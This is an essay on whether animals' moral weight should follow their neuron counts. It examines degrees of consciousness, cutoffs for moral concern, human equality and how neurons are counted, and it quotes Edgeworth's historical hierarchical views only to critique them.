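Crows probably rank above octopuses on unity, though by less than one might expect. Birds lack the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain. A pigeon trained to respond to an object seen with one eye can usually respond with the other eye only if the object appeared in the lower front part of its view, where it pecks. An octopus's processing centres are probably even less unified, and Birch and colleagues leave open whether an octopus has one point of view, two or even nine.

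The crow family also has the stronger evidence for temporality. Scrub-jays plan ahead when they store food, and ravens save tools and tokens for later tasks, though critics dispute how flexible this planning is. Cuttlefish, which are relatives of octopuses, can remember whether they saw or smelt something, which may indicate conscious recall. Magpies have reportedly noticed marks on their own bodies when looking in a mirror, which is some evidence of selfhood. The case for selfhood in octopuses rests mainly on the argument that any complex animal that moves must distinguish its own movements from events around it.

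Suppose that we turned these impressions into scores out of ten. The numbers here are invented, and they leave out evaluative richness.

| | Crow | Octopus |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 8 | 6 |
| Touch and taste | 3 | 9 |
| Unity | 6 | 3 |
| Temporality | 8 | 5 |
| Selfhood | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

If every row counts equally, the crow scores 30 and the octopus 25, but if touch and taste count double, the octopus scores 34 and the crow 33. No fact about crows or octopuses determines how much touch should count relative to vision, so neither animal is more conscious overall, even if we know everything about both.

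Lee suggests that if consciousness has both degrees and dimensions, it may sometimes be indeterminate which of two creatures is more conscious. An animal that was ahead on every dimension would still be more conscious overall. Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder (2017) also treat consciousness as both graded and multidimensional. But neuron count ranks every pair of animals, including pairs like the crow and the octopus that may have no definite ranking by consciousness.

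One could also object that the profiles describe what an animal's experience is like, not how conscious the animal is. A crow's colour vision, for example, has no obvious bearing on how conscious the crow is. Unity is harder to classify, since an octopus with nine points of view might be nine separate conscious subjects. The objection seems right about most of the dimensions. If so, a single scale of consciousness is still possible, but most of the evidence anyone could use to place animals on it is irrelevant.

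The table's most important gap for moral weight is that it leaves out how sophisticated an animal's evaluations of goods and harms are. Rats will enter a cold chamber to drink a sugar solution, and they put up with lower temperatures for sweeter drinks. Iguanas and hermit crabs make similar trade-offs. Such experiments suggest that an animal weighs different goods and harms on a common scale, but Birch and colleagues note that nobody has yet compared the sophistication of these evaluations across species.

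### Whether the degrees would follow neuron count

Neuron count isn't itself a degree of consciousness, because it fails Lee's condition. A woman under deep anaesthesia may have no experience, but she still has all her neurons. At most, neuron count could be a rough guide to how conscious different animals are when awake.

Integrated information theory is a natural place to look for a connection between neuron count and degree of consciousness, because it identifies consciousness with a quantity, Φ, and holds that systems with more Φ are more conscious. Φ measures how far the present state of a whole system constrains its past and future states beyond what its parts do separately.

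Φ depends on how neurons are connected as well as on how many there are. A network in which signals never loop back has a Φ of zero, however large it is. The human cerebellum contains about 69 billion of our 86 billion neurons, but defenders of the theory think it adds little to consciousness because it consists of many small circuits that work largely independently. The few people born without a cerebellum are conscious. With a scaling exponent of 1, the neuron-count formula would give someone who lacked only the cerebellum's neurons a weight of about 0.2. Cutting the corpus callosum, as surgeons have sometimes done to treat epilepsy, leaves the number of neurons in the cortex almost unchanged, but the theory implies that the operation can split one conscious system into two.

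Among brains with the same layout, a larger one might well have a higher Φ, so the theory could support a rough link between consciousness and neuron count among, say, closely related mammals. But we can't check this directly, because calculating Φ requires comparing different ways of dividing the system, and even a roundworm's 302 neurons can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10^90 ways.

Global workspace theory makes the link between neuron count and consciousness weaker. If an animal's degree of consciousness depends on how many systems receive the broadcast, the number of neurons in each system doesn't matter. Extra neurons in the visual areas might sharpen an animal's sight without expanding its workspace. Suppose, for illustration, that a human workspace serves 20 systems and a honeybee's serves five. The bee would then be a quarter as conscious as a person, although it has only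 about a million neurons, or 1/86,000 of the human number. To get a quarter from the formula, the scaling exponent would have to be about 0.12, which is close to zero, the exponent that gives every animal with a brain the same weight.

A supporter of neuron counts could reply that bigger brains tend to have more systems, and more elaborate ones. That may be true on average, but it makes neuron count a stand-in for features that researchers could study directly. On Greenfield's dimmer-switch view, consciousness depends on how many neurons are active together. This is closer to counting neurons, but the number active together changes from moment to moment in a single brain while the total stays the same.

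The dimensions in Birch and colleagues' profiles don't reliably follow neuron count either. In one experiment, cleaner wrasse, small reef fish, scraped their throats much more often when they could see a coloured mark there in a mirror than when the mark was transparent or there was no mirror. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this, but dogs, whose brains are far larger, generally fail mirror tests. Dogs may care more about smell than appearance, which is another reason not to expect a single ranking.

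### Whether a more conscious pain is a worse pain

If cows are more conscious than chickens, a broken leg might hurt a cow more than it hurts a chicken, or the two might feel equal pain and the cow might just have a richer experience.

Lee treats subjectivity as one aspect of phenomenal character, so two pains that differed in subjectivity would have to differ somehow in what they were like, but not necessarily in how unpleasant they were. Turning up the light in a room changes how everything in it looks, but it doesn't make a broken chair more broken. A defender of the dimmer switch view could answer that pain is nothing more than a feeling, so dimming the feeling reduces the pain. Less conscious animals would then have smaller welfare ranges. But this answer relies on a substantial further claim about pain, which doesn't follow from the existence of degrees of consciousness.

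Ordinary human pain does not fit well with the idea that more consciousness means more suffering. Someone who wakes at night with a cramp can be in severe pain before they know where they are. A person in agony may notice almost nothing else, so their perceptual richness is low when the pain is worst.

Evaluative richness, or how finely an animal evaluates its situation, sounds closer to what matters, but it doesn't measure how bad the animal's worst feelings are. Some animals may register every small change in comfort, while others respond only to large ones. An animal that responds only to large changes might have just two feelings about its body, contentment and agony, so it could have low evaluative richness and still suffer intensely.

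A richer mind can add suffering before and after a pain without changing the pain itself. A woman who expects an operation may dread it for weeks and remember it for years. She may also take comfort in knowing why it is happening and when it will end, which a calf cannot know. Awareness of the past and future can therefore increase or reduce the total harm.

Degrees of consciousness would matter most if pain felt bad only when an animal was aware of being in pain. *degrees of consciousness* (2019), a commentary on Lycan's view, asks whether pain still matters in an animal that is in pain but doesn't know it. If "doesn't know it" means that the animal can't think about its pain, the pain could still hurt just as much, as it presumably does in a baby. If it means that the animal feels nothing, a hedonist would see no harm. A less conscious animal would suffer less from the same injury only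 if this awareness could vary between those extremes and the badness of the pain depended on it.

Someone might instead hold that equal pains matter more in more conscious creatures. This view is a form of hierarchicalism and needs its own moral argument.

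## Whether moral concern needs a cutoff

Part of the appeal of neuron-count weighting is that it seems to need no cutoff, and so never puts two nearly identical animals on opposite sides of a line. The argument from continuity says that any acceptable view must share this feature:

1. Animals form a series, from the simplest to the most complex, in which neighbours differ only slightly.
2. A slight difference between two animals can't justify giving no concern to one and full concern to the other.
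3. So concern must rise gradually along the series.

### The two premises

The biology mostly supports the first premise. *Welfare-aligned Sentience* (2019), a paper in animal welfare science, notes that animals in every group examined so far respond to their surroundings in ways that seem to help them survive. These responses range from very simple to very sophisticated, and the old lines between sentient and insentient species are increasingly blurred. There are still gaps between living species, but extinct ancestors would fill most of them.

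However, animals that differ slightly in one respect, such as neuron count, may differ greatly in another, and people disagree about which respect matters. According to a 2023 critique of the animal ethicist Peter Singer on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, his choice to draw the line at sentience depends on hedonism. On a view like Aristotle's, some living things that aren't sentient also have interests, while a view that requires a sense of meaning or purpose limits interests to some sentient animals. Ranking animals by neuron count might put them badly out of order on either view.

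The second premise is plausible only if the difference is slight in every respect that matters morally. Suppose that consciousness has a sharp threshold, which Schwitzgebel thinks unlikely, and that it falls between two almost identical toads. Only one of them would feel pain if burned, so the similarity of their brains would be no reason to treat them alike. The argument from continuity therefore can't persuade anyone who already believes in a sharp threshold of consciousness.

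If consciousness has borderline cases instead, the premise looks more plausible, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. A toad that is a borderline case might be neither determinately owed full concern nor determinately owed none, which is different from being owed half. Suppose a barber charges bald men half price. The vagueness of "bald" doesn't entitle a borderline bald man to a quarter off, though the barber might sensibly settle on that price.

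"Full concern" is also ambiguous. It could mean that every animal counts as much as a person, or only that equal feelings count equally. Unitarians accept the second claim. On their view, if the first animal in the series to feel anything has only a tiny amount of experience, like Schwitzgebel's luminous penny, concern begins at an exact point, but at a level near zero. Concern would jump sharply only if the simplest sentient animals could already suffer intensely, and then they would differ much more than slightly from their insentient neighbours.

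The neuron-count formula already has a cutoff, because it gives no weight to animals without neurons, such as sponges. When a = 1, it gives a roundworm, with 302 neurons, about 3.5 billionths of a person's moral weight. But if roundworms feel nothing, a hedonist should give them none. Hedonists who use the formula therefore have to decide first whether an animal is sentient, which adds a second cutoff, sharp or blurred.

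### Between a shrimp and an oyster

Singer holds that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things, and that equal interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species. In the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975), he suggested that somewhere between a shrimp and an oyster was a reasonable place to draw the line for moral concern, based on his estimate of where the capacity to suffer ends.

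Singer has revised his estimate of which animals can suffer several times. Christopher Cox reported in Slate in 2010 that later editions of Singer's book advised against eating oysters, because nobody could be confident either that they feel pain or that they don't. By 2010 Singer thought the doubt was too slight to justify avoiding sustainably produced oysters. In an interview with The Tyee (2023), he described a "gray area" among the invertebrates. He thought there was good evidence of pain in octopuses, squid, lobsters and crabs, but that pain in oysters was very unlikely. According to The Conversation, the revised edition of his book also discusses evidence that some insects may have some sentience. One would expect such revisions if the line depends on evidence about who can suffer. They don't suggest that Singer ever thought a shrimp's pain mattered less than an equal pain in a dog.

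Cox, who eats oysters but otherwise follows a vegan diet, argued that oysters are unlikely to feel anything like human pain because they have no central nervous system. They also can't move away from an injury. He objected that Singer's reason for sparing them would protect plants as well, since nobody can be completely certain that alfalfa feels no pain.

The argument from continuity is weak against a line between shrimps and oysters, because the two animals are very different. A shrimp has eyes, a brain and legs, while an adult oyster stays in one place. But scallops, which are bivalves like oysters, have dozens of eyes and swim by clapping their shells, so someone who eats oysters but not shrimps still has to decide about scallops.

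### A minimum followed by equality

One compromise is to require a minimum level of brain complexity and then give equal weight to every animal that reaches it. The argument for equal weight is that an experience matters according to how good or bad it is by the animal's own standards. Tomasik suggests on Reducing Suffering that a stubbed toe may involve more nerve tissue in a person than a fatal electric shock does in a fruit fly. Yet the stubbed toe is trivial to the person, while the shock may be the fly's most overwhelming experience.

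Preferences raise a similar problem of comparison, which Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe. In standard decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so as to represent an agent's choices. If u is one such function, then

v(x) = c·u(x) + d, where c > 0

represents exactly the same choices. The numbers therefore show how strongly an agent prefers one thing compared with its other preferences, but not compared with anyone else's. Comparing two agents requires some further rule. One simple rule gives each agent's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1.

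Rules that give every agent an equal say in this way need a cutoff, or they also cover absurdly simple systems. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a complex mind. Tomasik's example is the branch predictor, a circuit in a computer's processor. When a program's next instruction depends on a result that isn't ready yet, the circuit guesses which way the program will go so that the processor can keep working. We could describe the circuit as a tiny agent whose only goal is to guess correctly. A wrong guess is then its worst possible outcome and scores 0, the same as a conscious zebra's worst possible death. If a processor made a billion guesses a second and got 99% of them right, it would have ten million of these worst possible outcomes every second.

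Tomasik notes that the circuit's goal could instead be described as keeping delays short. An ordinary wrong guess would then be a small setback, and the worst outcome, an endless delay, would be rare. This is less absurd, but both descriptions fit the same circuit, so how much its mistakes matter depends on which description we choose.

A hedonist can answer that a branch predictor feels nothing and so has no welfare to weigh. This sets a cutoff at sentience, but a similar problem could arise just above it. A creature might have only two feelings, mild comfort and mild discomfort. If every animal's worst experience counts the same, this creature's discomfort is as bad as a person's torture. Singer's principle avoids this result because it gives equal importance to equal feelings, and the creature's discomfort is only mild.

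Tomasik finds the compromise less attractive than a continuous weighting because it would produce "absurd edge cases on the boundary of inclusion". If the minimum were 100,000 neurons, an animal with 100,001 would count as much as a person, while one with 99,999 would count for nothing. It would be better to let any number of animals just below the minimum die in agony than to let one just above it have an itch. If an animal just above the minimum lost a few neurons in an accident, it would stop mattering, even if it struggled as hard as before.

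Someone might defend a minimum neuron count as a convenient rule, like a minimum driving age. Maturity develops gradually, but we use an age limit because testing everyone's maturity would be too much trouble. If the neuron minimum is a similar rule, Tomasik's objection still applies to whatever the rule stands in for.

We can avoid the edge cases of a sharp cutoff without having weight keep rising up to the human neuron count. Suppose weight is zero up to 50,000 neurons, rises steadily to 1 at 150,000, and then stays at 1. Each neuron within that range adds 1/100,000 of full weight, so a small difference in neuron count never makes a large difference in weight. A garden snail, with 60,000 neurons, has a weight of 0.1. Honeybees, chickens, cows and people all have a weight of 1.

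This rule satisfies the argument from continuity, yet it makes a honeybee's welfare count as much as a person's. The argument supports a smooth rise somewhere, but it doesn't settle where the rise begins or ends. Giving a chicken 1/390 of a person's moral weight requires another reason to think that extra neurons keep adding weight beyond a bee's neuron count.

### An unknown threshold

Weights can also come out smooth because we don't know where a sharp threshold is. In a letter to Singer, Tomasik (2005), then in his first year at college, suggested discounting insect pain tenfold if insects have a one in ten chance of being sentient. The same reasoning works for any animal:

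expected weight = probability that the animal is above the threshold × its weight if it is

For example, suppose that animals above the threshold have a weight of 1 and those below it have none. We think the threshold lies somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million neurons. We also think it is equally likely to fall between 10,000 and 100,000, between 100,000 and 1 million, or between 1 million and 10 million, and we spread our guesses evenly on a logarithmic scale. For an animal with n neurons in this range, the probability of being above the threshold is

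(log₁₀ n − 4) / 3

| Animal | Neurons | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 0 |
| Garden snail | 60,000 | 0.26 |
| Honeybee | 1 million | 0.67 |
| Chicken | 220 million | 1 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 |

Within the range, doubling an animal's neurons adds about 0.1 to its expected weight. This gradual rise comes entirely from our uncertainty about where the threshold lies, because we assumed that the weight itself jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. If we learned that the threshold was between 100,000 and 200,000 neurons, the snail's expected weight would fall to 0 and the bee's would rise to 1, although neither animal had changed. A smooth curve of expected weights is therefore no evidence that weight itself is graded.

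The two can also call for different decisions. If snails have a weight of 0.26, killing 100 of them does as much harm as killing 26 animals of full weight. If 0.26 is instead the probability that snails count fully, all 100 are on the same side of the threshold, so the harm is equivalent to either 100 such deaths or none. The expected harm is the same, but someone especially keen to avoid very bad outcomes might take more care in the second case. Research would also be more valuable in that case, since it could show which side of the threshold snails are on. Tomasik suggested in his letter that funding more research on pain in simpler animals might be the best choice.

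Expected weights also handle Cox's point about alfalfa better than a rule of sparing anything that might feel pain. Alfalfa gets a tiny weight because it is very unlikely to feel anything. An oyster gets more weight if it is more likely to feel something, and that weight can change with the evidence, as Singer's advice did.

But uncertainty about sentience can't justify the low weights that the neuron-count formula gives to farmed birds and mammals. To give a chicken a weight of 1/390 because of this uncertainty alone, we would have to put the odds against chickens being sentient at 389 to 1. *Welfare-aligned Sentience* notes that vertebrates are generally regarded as sentient. The probability of sentience doesn't have to follow neuron count either, and researchers who estimate it for particular species also look at behaviour and anatomy.

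### Equality among humans

If an animal's moral weight depends on its neuron count, a person's presumably should too. Someone with 10% fewer neurons than average would then count for 10% less than the average person at a = 1, and 19% less at a = 2. Tomasik raises this problem on Reducing Suffering, where he asks whether people with permanent intellectual disabilities would matter less if complex brains mattered more. Men also have slightly larger brains than women on average. Almost everyone rejects the conclusion that such differences make some people matter less than others.

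A defender of the formula might reply that it compares species averages, so every human has a weight of 1. Raffael Fasel, a legal scholar, defends a similar approach to legal rights. He would grant them to whole species, so that all humans remain equal and some other animals can have rights too. *In defence of sentient rights* (Cochrane, 2026) objects that species membership in itself has no more moral importance than eye colour. This objection is especially awkward for the neuron-count formula. If a man matters more than a chicken because of his neurons, his weight should depend on his own neuron count rather than the average for his species.

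Tomasik suggests another reply, that treating all people as equals prevents resentment and abuse. Plenty of historical evidence supports this claim, but the reply makes equality merely a useful policy. On this view, a doctor who gave a disabled patient worse care and was never found out would be doing little wrong.

A more promising approach is to deny that human equality depends on equal capacities. In *Animal Liberation*, Singer points out that people differ in many abilities, including their capacities for pleasure and pain. If equality required people to be alike in these ways, we would have to give it up. He instead understands equality as a principle about how to treat people, which requires giving the same consideration to the same interests.

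In *The Argument From Marginal Cases*, the blogger jefftk considers the view that suffering matters only in beings with capacities such as language, compassion or abstract reasoning. He observes that very young children probably lack these capacities too, and that no line on any scale of valued traits would separate all people from all animals. He grants that this is a strong argument against excluding animals, although he counts only humans morally.

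Neuron count avoids the problem with babies, since newborns have about as many cortical neurons as adults. But it doesn't avoid the problem with people who have brain damage or the few who are born without a cerebellum.

### Mr Pongo and the lower classes

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth built a theory in the 1870s that gave more to beings with a greater capacity for pleasure, and he applied it to people as well as animals. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, sets out the mathematics. The pleasure of a sentient being s is

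π_s = k_s (f(y_s) − f(β_s))

where y_s is the amount of stimulus it receives and β_s is the smallest amount that gives it any pleasure. The function f rises more and more slowly as the stimulus increases, and k_s is the being's capacity for pleasure. Edgeworth wanted to divide a fixed quantity of resources so as to make the total of these pleasures as large as possible.

Total pleasure is largest when a little more for any one being would add as much pleasure as a little more for any other. If f is a logarithm, as in the law of sensation proposed by the psychologist Gustav Fechner, this happens when each being's share is proportional to its capacity. Suppose a man has twice a gorilla's capacity, and they have 30 kilograms of fruit to share. Provided both get enough to feel some pleasure, the man should get 20 kilograms and the gorilla 10. If their capacities were equal, each should get 15.

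Edgeworth counted a unit of pleasure the same in everyone, so he was a unitarian in modern terms. But he wrote in 1877 that sound utilitarianism never meant that Mr Pongo, a famous gorilla of the time, "was to count for one". He also argued that if some people were natural slaves, as Aristotle believed, utilitarians would have to support a privileged class.

He qualified this in the same book. He thought equality was best among what he called the modern Aryan races. He thought privilege was justified only across a wide gap, such as the one between humans and apes, or perhaps between the ranks and races of the ancient world. He also noted that a hundred philosophers would enjoy more happiness than a hundred monkeys, but the food that kept the monkeys healthy might not feed even twenty philosophers.

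Two years later he wrote, more harshly, that the happiness of some of the lower classes might be sacrificed to that of the higher classes, and that education should go mainly to the most advanced. He argued that supposed differences in capacity gave utilitarian grounds for the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. He appealed to heredity to dismiss the objection that these differences come from education. He conceded that capacity for pleasure could be judged only roughly.

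Baccini argues that the theory was biased towards hierarchy from the start. The economist Peter Newman thought that Edgeworth had a reasonable theory about individual differences and later corrupted it with eugenics. The mathematics partly supports Newman, because it implies equal shares whenever capacities are equal. Edgeworth's views about women and the poor came from assumptions he had no good evidence for. But Baccini is right that the theory has no safeguard against such assumptions, since anyone who accepts it and believes that a group has less capacity for pleasure must conclude that the group should get less.

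Neuron counts can be measured, unlike Edgeworth's "order of evolution", but people can misuse them too. If men turned out to have slightly more neurons than women, that would not be evidence that a broken arm hurts a man more.

### Unequal interests and unequal status

The philosopher David DeGrazia (2008), whose paper Tomasik discusses on Reducing Suffering, describes two ways humans might matter more than other animals. He calls the unitarian one the unequal interests model, in which hitting a man is worse than hitting a raccoon if the man suffers more. In the hierarchical one, which he calls the unequal consideration model, hitting the man is worse even if both suffer equally.

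The objection from human equality is much weaker against the first model. If neuron count is only a rough guide to how much an animal can suffer, there is no reason to use it for people, because we have better evidence. We can ask a woman how much pain she is in and watch how she behaves. Neuron count may also be useless for comparing brains that differ by 10%, even if it is useful for brains that differ by a factor of 390. And if two patients are in different amounts of pain, giving the only dose of morphine to the one who is suffering more still treats them as equals.

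The second model, in which neuron count determines how much a given pain matters, is harder to defend. It implies that if two patients are in exactly the same pain, the one with fewer neurons has a weaker claim to morphine.

DeGrazia used people's reactions to insects to argue that sentient beings can differ in moral status. If insects are sentient and all sentient beings have equal status, then people routinely harm trillions of their equals, and we should be anxious to find out whether insects are sentient. Most people don't think we need to be so concerned, and he took this to suggest that insects would have a lower status than humans even if they were sentient. But people may be unconcerned because they think insects feel very little, or probably nothing. Tomasik adds that we have a motive to disregard small brains, since life would be much harder if we had to worry about them.

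Tomasik also doubts that the two models are distinct. In his view, we couldn't measure an amount of suffering just by examining a brain, and judging that a human suffers more than a raccoon is partly a matter of caring more about the human. This may be true of comparisons between species, but within our own species the difference between the models seems clear enough. A doctor has good reason to treat one patient before another because he is in more pain, but not because he has a bigger brain.

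The philosopher Shelly Kagan has given the best-known recent defence of unequal status. As Shulman and Bostrom summarise it, Kagan multiplies the importance of an interest by its holder's degree of moral status, which depends on various psychological attributes and potentials. If a raccoon had a fifth of a man's status, five units of its suffering would count as much as one unit of his. Counting potentials raises the status of infants, who will develop the relevant abilities. Adults with severe and permanent disabilities are a harder case. Kagan has suggested that their status is raised by the fact that they could have been persons, but by less than if they actually were, so some inequality among humans remains.

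Other philosophers hold that all humans have "full moral status", which no being can exceed. Kagan rejects this limit, because a being could surpass every human in the abilities that give humans their status. If moral weight depended on neuron count, a limit could make all people equal, but only if it were low enough to include everyone. A person born without a cerebellum might have about 17 billion neurons. A limit set there would also give full status to gorillas, which have an estimated 33 billion. If weight were proportional to neuron count below the limit, a chicken's weight would rise from 1/390 of a person's to about 1/77.

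Fasel objects to any view that bases rights on how much of some ability an individual has, because ranking people this way makes those at the bottom vulnerable. He thinks the objection applies to sentience too, because some kinds of sentience are more elaborate than others and may involve more intense feelings and stronger interests. If a gorilla has weightier rights than a goldfish because it is more sentient, then people with richer experiences should have weightier rights than other people.

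In the first of his three replies, Cochrane argues that Fasel confuses differences in what creatures experience with differences in the capacity to experience anything. On his view, a creature with only dim experience still has that capacity, and every creature either has a stake in how its life goes or doesn't. This assumes that there are no borderline cases. But even if there are, almost all people are far from the borderline, so human equality doesn't depend on the assumption.

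Cochrane's second reply is that having a property can matter even if having more of it doesn't. A census, for example, counts everyone alive on the day once, however healthy they are. Cochrane cites George Sher's view that someone who is only half conscious is just as complete a subject of experience as an alert genius. This is a moral claim, and someone who believes in degrees of consciousness could reject it. But it is very plausible, since killing a drowsy man would be no less wrong than killing an alert one.

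If degrees of sentience do matter, Cochrane would set a threshold and give equal rights to everyone above it. He admits that any threshold is hard to set without being arbitrary, but he thinks setting one is easier for sentience than for moral personhood, which combines many abilities, such as empathy, moral reasoning and an understanding of oneself over time. His proposal is again the compromise of equality above a minimum, and it has the same absurd cases near the threshold, though they would probably involve very simple animals rather than people.

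Basing rights on sentience excludes humans who have permanently lost all consciousness. Cochrane accepts this but stresses that they are few. People in temporary comas keep their rights, as sleepers do, and brain scans suggest that some patients diagnosed as permanently vegetative are still aware. Families' interests and wider social values also limit what anyone may do to those who are permanently unconscious.

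Animals can have equal rights without having equally strong interests. Cochrane thinks a gorilla's interest in staying alive is often stronger than a goldfish's, because the gorilla can look further ahead and make plans.

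## What neuron counts show about intelligence and the intensity of feeling

For a unitarian, neuron count matters only as evidence of how much an animal can feel. Some counts are uncertain, and inferring how much an animal can feel from a correct count is even harder than counting its neurons.

### How researchers count neurons

In the older method, stereology, researchers slice a brain thinly, count the neurons in small sample areas under a microscope and use those counts to estimate the total. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator, which dissolves the brain first. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes how it works. Researchers grind each part of the brain in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei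 gives the number of cells. A fluorescent dye makes the nuclei visible, and shaking spreads them evenly through the liquid. If a tenth of a microlitre contains 100 nuclei, then 100 millilitres contain 100 million. An antibody then marks a protein that occurs in the nuclei of most neurons but not in other cells. If half the nuclei carry the mark, that part of the brain had 50 million neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack the protein, but these neurons are too rare to affect the totals much.

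Most of the figures below come from this method. The human figure is the average in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and the elephant figure is from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). Fabiano collected the figures for pigs and chickens. The data for tilapia, a common farmed fish, are from *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons Across but Not Within* (Teles, Melo and colleagues, 2025). Tomasik gives the honeybee figure on Reducing Suffering, and the fruit fly figure comes from a complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain that an international team published in 2024.

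| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Weight if a = 1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | 3 | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 | *The uniqueness of the human brain* |
| Pig | 2.2 billion | 1/39 | Fabiano |
| Chicken | 221 million | 1/390 | Fabiano |
| Tilapia, up to 34 g | 0.6 to 16 million | 1/150,000 to 1/5,200 | Teles and colleagues |
| Honeybee | 950,000 | 1/91,000 | Reducing Suffering |
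| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1/610,000 | 2024 wiring diagram |

Fabiano could find no neuron count for cattle, so he used the greater kudu, an African antelope with 6.1 billion neurons, although its brain weighs 308 grams and a cow's weighs 480. Alexander's comparison of beef and chicken also lacked a count for cattle. Shriver points out in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight* that Alexander's cow figure came from other ruminants of about a cow's size.

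The data on farmed fish are worse. Teles and colleagues' largest tilapia weighed 34 grams, while farmed carp and salmon commonly reach a kilogram or more. Some calculations have given a salmon 10 million neurons, an estimate for a zebrafish weighing less than a gram. Extrapolating from body weight, with a correction for the small brains of fish, gives about 130 million for a three-kilogram salmon. At a = 1, choosing the higher figure multiplies a salmon's moral weight by 13. The extrapolation could be far off, since neuron count doesn't always rise much with size. By Fabiano's figures, a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has only 1.8 times as many neurons as a 92-gram one. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* includes four trout, but most large farmed fish still lack a direct count.

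The tilapia figures vary so widely because of how the fish grew up. Teles and colleagues put newly hatched fish from the same stock into identical tanks, in groups of 15, 30, 60 or 120, and fed them as much as they would eat. They examined ten fish from each tank at five months and ten more at a year. The fish in crowded tanks stayed smaller and had fewer neurons, and across both ages the highest count was 28 times the lowest. If moral weight depends on an individual's own neurons, a farmer who crowds tilapia makes each of them matter less. Using the species average would avoid that, but the average would depend on how people keep the fish.

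### Which neurons to count

At a = 1, the table gives an elephant three times the moral weight of a person. However, 97.5% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* puts the elephant's cortex at 5.6 billion neurons, against about 16 billion in a person's. Counting only the cortex lowers the elephant's weight from 3 to 0.35. If a broken leg takes away the same share of an elephant's welfare as of a person's, then at a weight of 3 it is worse for one elephant to break a leg than for two people to, while at 0.35 it is worse for one person to break a leg than for two elephants to.

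Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, so a whole-brain count is mainly a count of cerebellar neurons. Since people born without a cerebellum are conscious, there is a good case for leaving it out. But fish and insects have no cortex, so counting only cortical neurons would give them no weight. Avoiding this would require deciding which parts of their brains serve the same function as the cortex.

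Neuron counts for whales can depend heavily on the counting method. An estimate based on stereology gave the pilot whale more than 37 billion neurons in the cortex, over twice the human number. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the dissolving method to check a stereological estimate for the minke whale. They took half the brain of a whale from the Icelandic hunt, divided its cortex into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each block and doubled the total. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, compared with the stereological estimate of 12.8 billion. The whole brain contained 57.5 billion neurons, 94% of them in the cerebellum.

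Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the earlier researchers sampled too little of the brain, since they used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. The two methods gave similar numbers for the brain's other cells, which suggests that the dissolving method hadn't lost material. The pilot whale figure now looks much too high, although Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues examined only one animal, of a different species. An earlier prediction from the brains of hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives, was about 3 billion neurons. At a = 1, the pilot whale's cortical weight is about 2.3 on the old estimate and 0.2 on the new one.

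Brain size is an unreliable guide to neuron count. Parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Shriver attributes birds' small neurons to the need to keep weight down for flight. An azure-winged magpie weighs 84 grams and has about 700 million neurons, over three times as many as a chicken. Weighting animals by neuron count would therefore give the magpie more moral weight than the chicken, although the magpie is much smaller.

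### Neurons and processing power

People usually use neuron counts as a proxy for how much information a brain can process. Neurons communicate mainly by sending brief electrical pulses, and Shriver lists other factors that affect processing capacity, including how many connections each neuron has, how far and how fast the pulses travel, and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these factors favour small brains. Neurons in small brains are closer together, and the brains use more energy per gram, which allows more frequent firing. A brain with a million neurons firing 20 times a second would send twice as many pulses as one with two million firing five times a second. Some invertebrates also rely more on neurons whose signals vary smoothly in strength, which makes brains even harder to compare.

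Shriver thinks the most relevant quantity would be how much information an animal can process in the parts of its brain involved in good and bad feelings. Neuron counts are attractive because researchers can measure them, but nobody can currently measure this processing capacity. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain that it doesn't show how often they fire or everything about how their connections behave. They add that no one has yet recorded every pulse from nearly every neuron at once in any animal, even the roundworm, which has 302 neurons.

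Adding neurons usually adds some capacity, as Shriver accepts. He considers three main ways this could increase an animal's moral weight. The extra neurons might make the animal more intelligent, make its feelings stronger, or give it abilities that smaller brains can't support. A fourth possibility, that large brains contain additional conscious subsystems, raises separate questions.

### Intelligence

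Fabiano argued that cognitive capacity is perhaps the most often cited basis for moral status, and that experts consider neuron count the best available proxy for intelligence.

The link between neurons and intelligence depends on which neurons one counts. Brain size is a poor measure of intelligence, since whales and elephants have bigger brains than people. Brain size relative to body size does no better, because it puts shrews above humans. Another measure compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body, but it puts capuchin monkeys above gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Herculano-Houzel has proposed that intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons. Humans have about twice as many as gorillas and orangutans, and the new minke whale count is similar to those for macaques and baboons. This ranking is plausible, but the fact that it puts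 humans first is weak evidence for it, because other measures lost favour partly for failing to do so. Shriver says that researchers who compare intelligence across species have no consensus that it follows neuron count.

Neuron count is also a poor guide to the number of things an animal does. Tomasik cites a tally of distinct behaviours in which worker honeybees have 59, moose 22, De Brazza's monkeys 44 and bottlenose dolphins 123. Such tallies depend on how finely the observer divides up behaviour. The bees' list, for example, counts biting an intruder and removing a dead bee from the hive separately. Even so, bees have more listed behaviours than moose, although a bee has about a million neurons and a moose presumably has billions.

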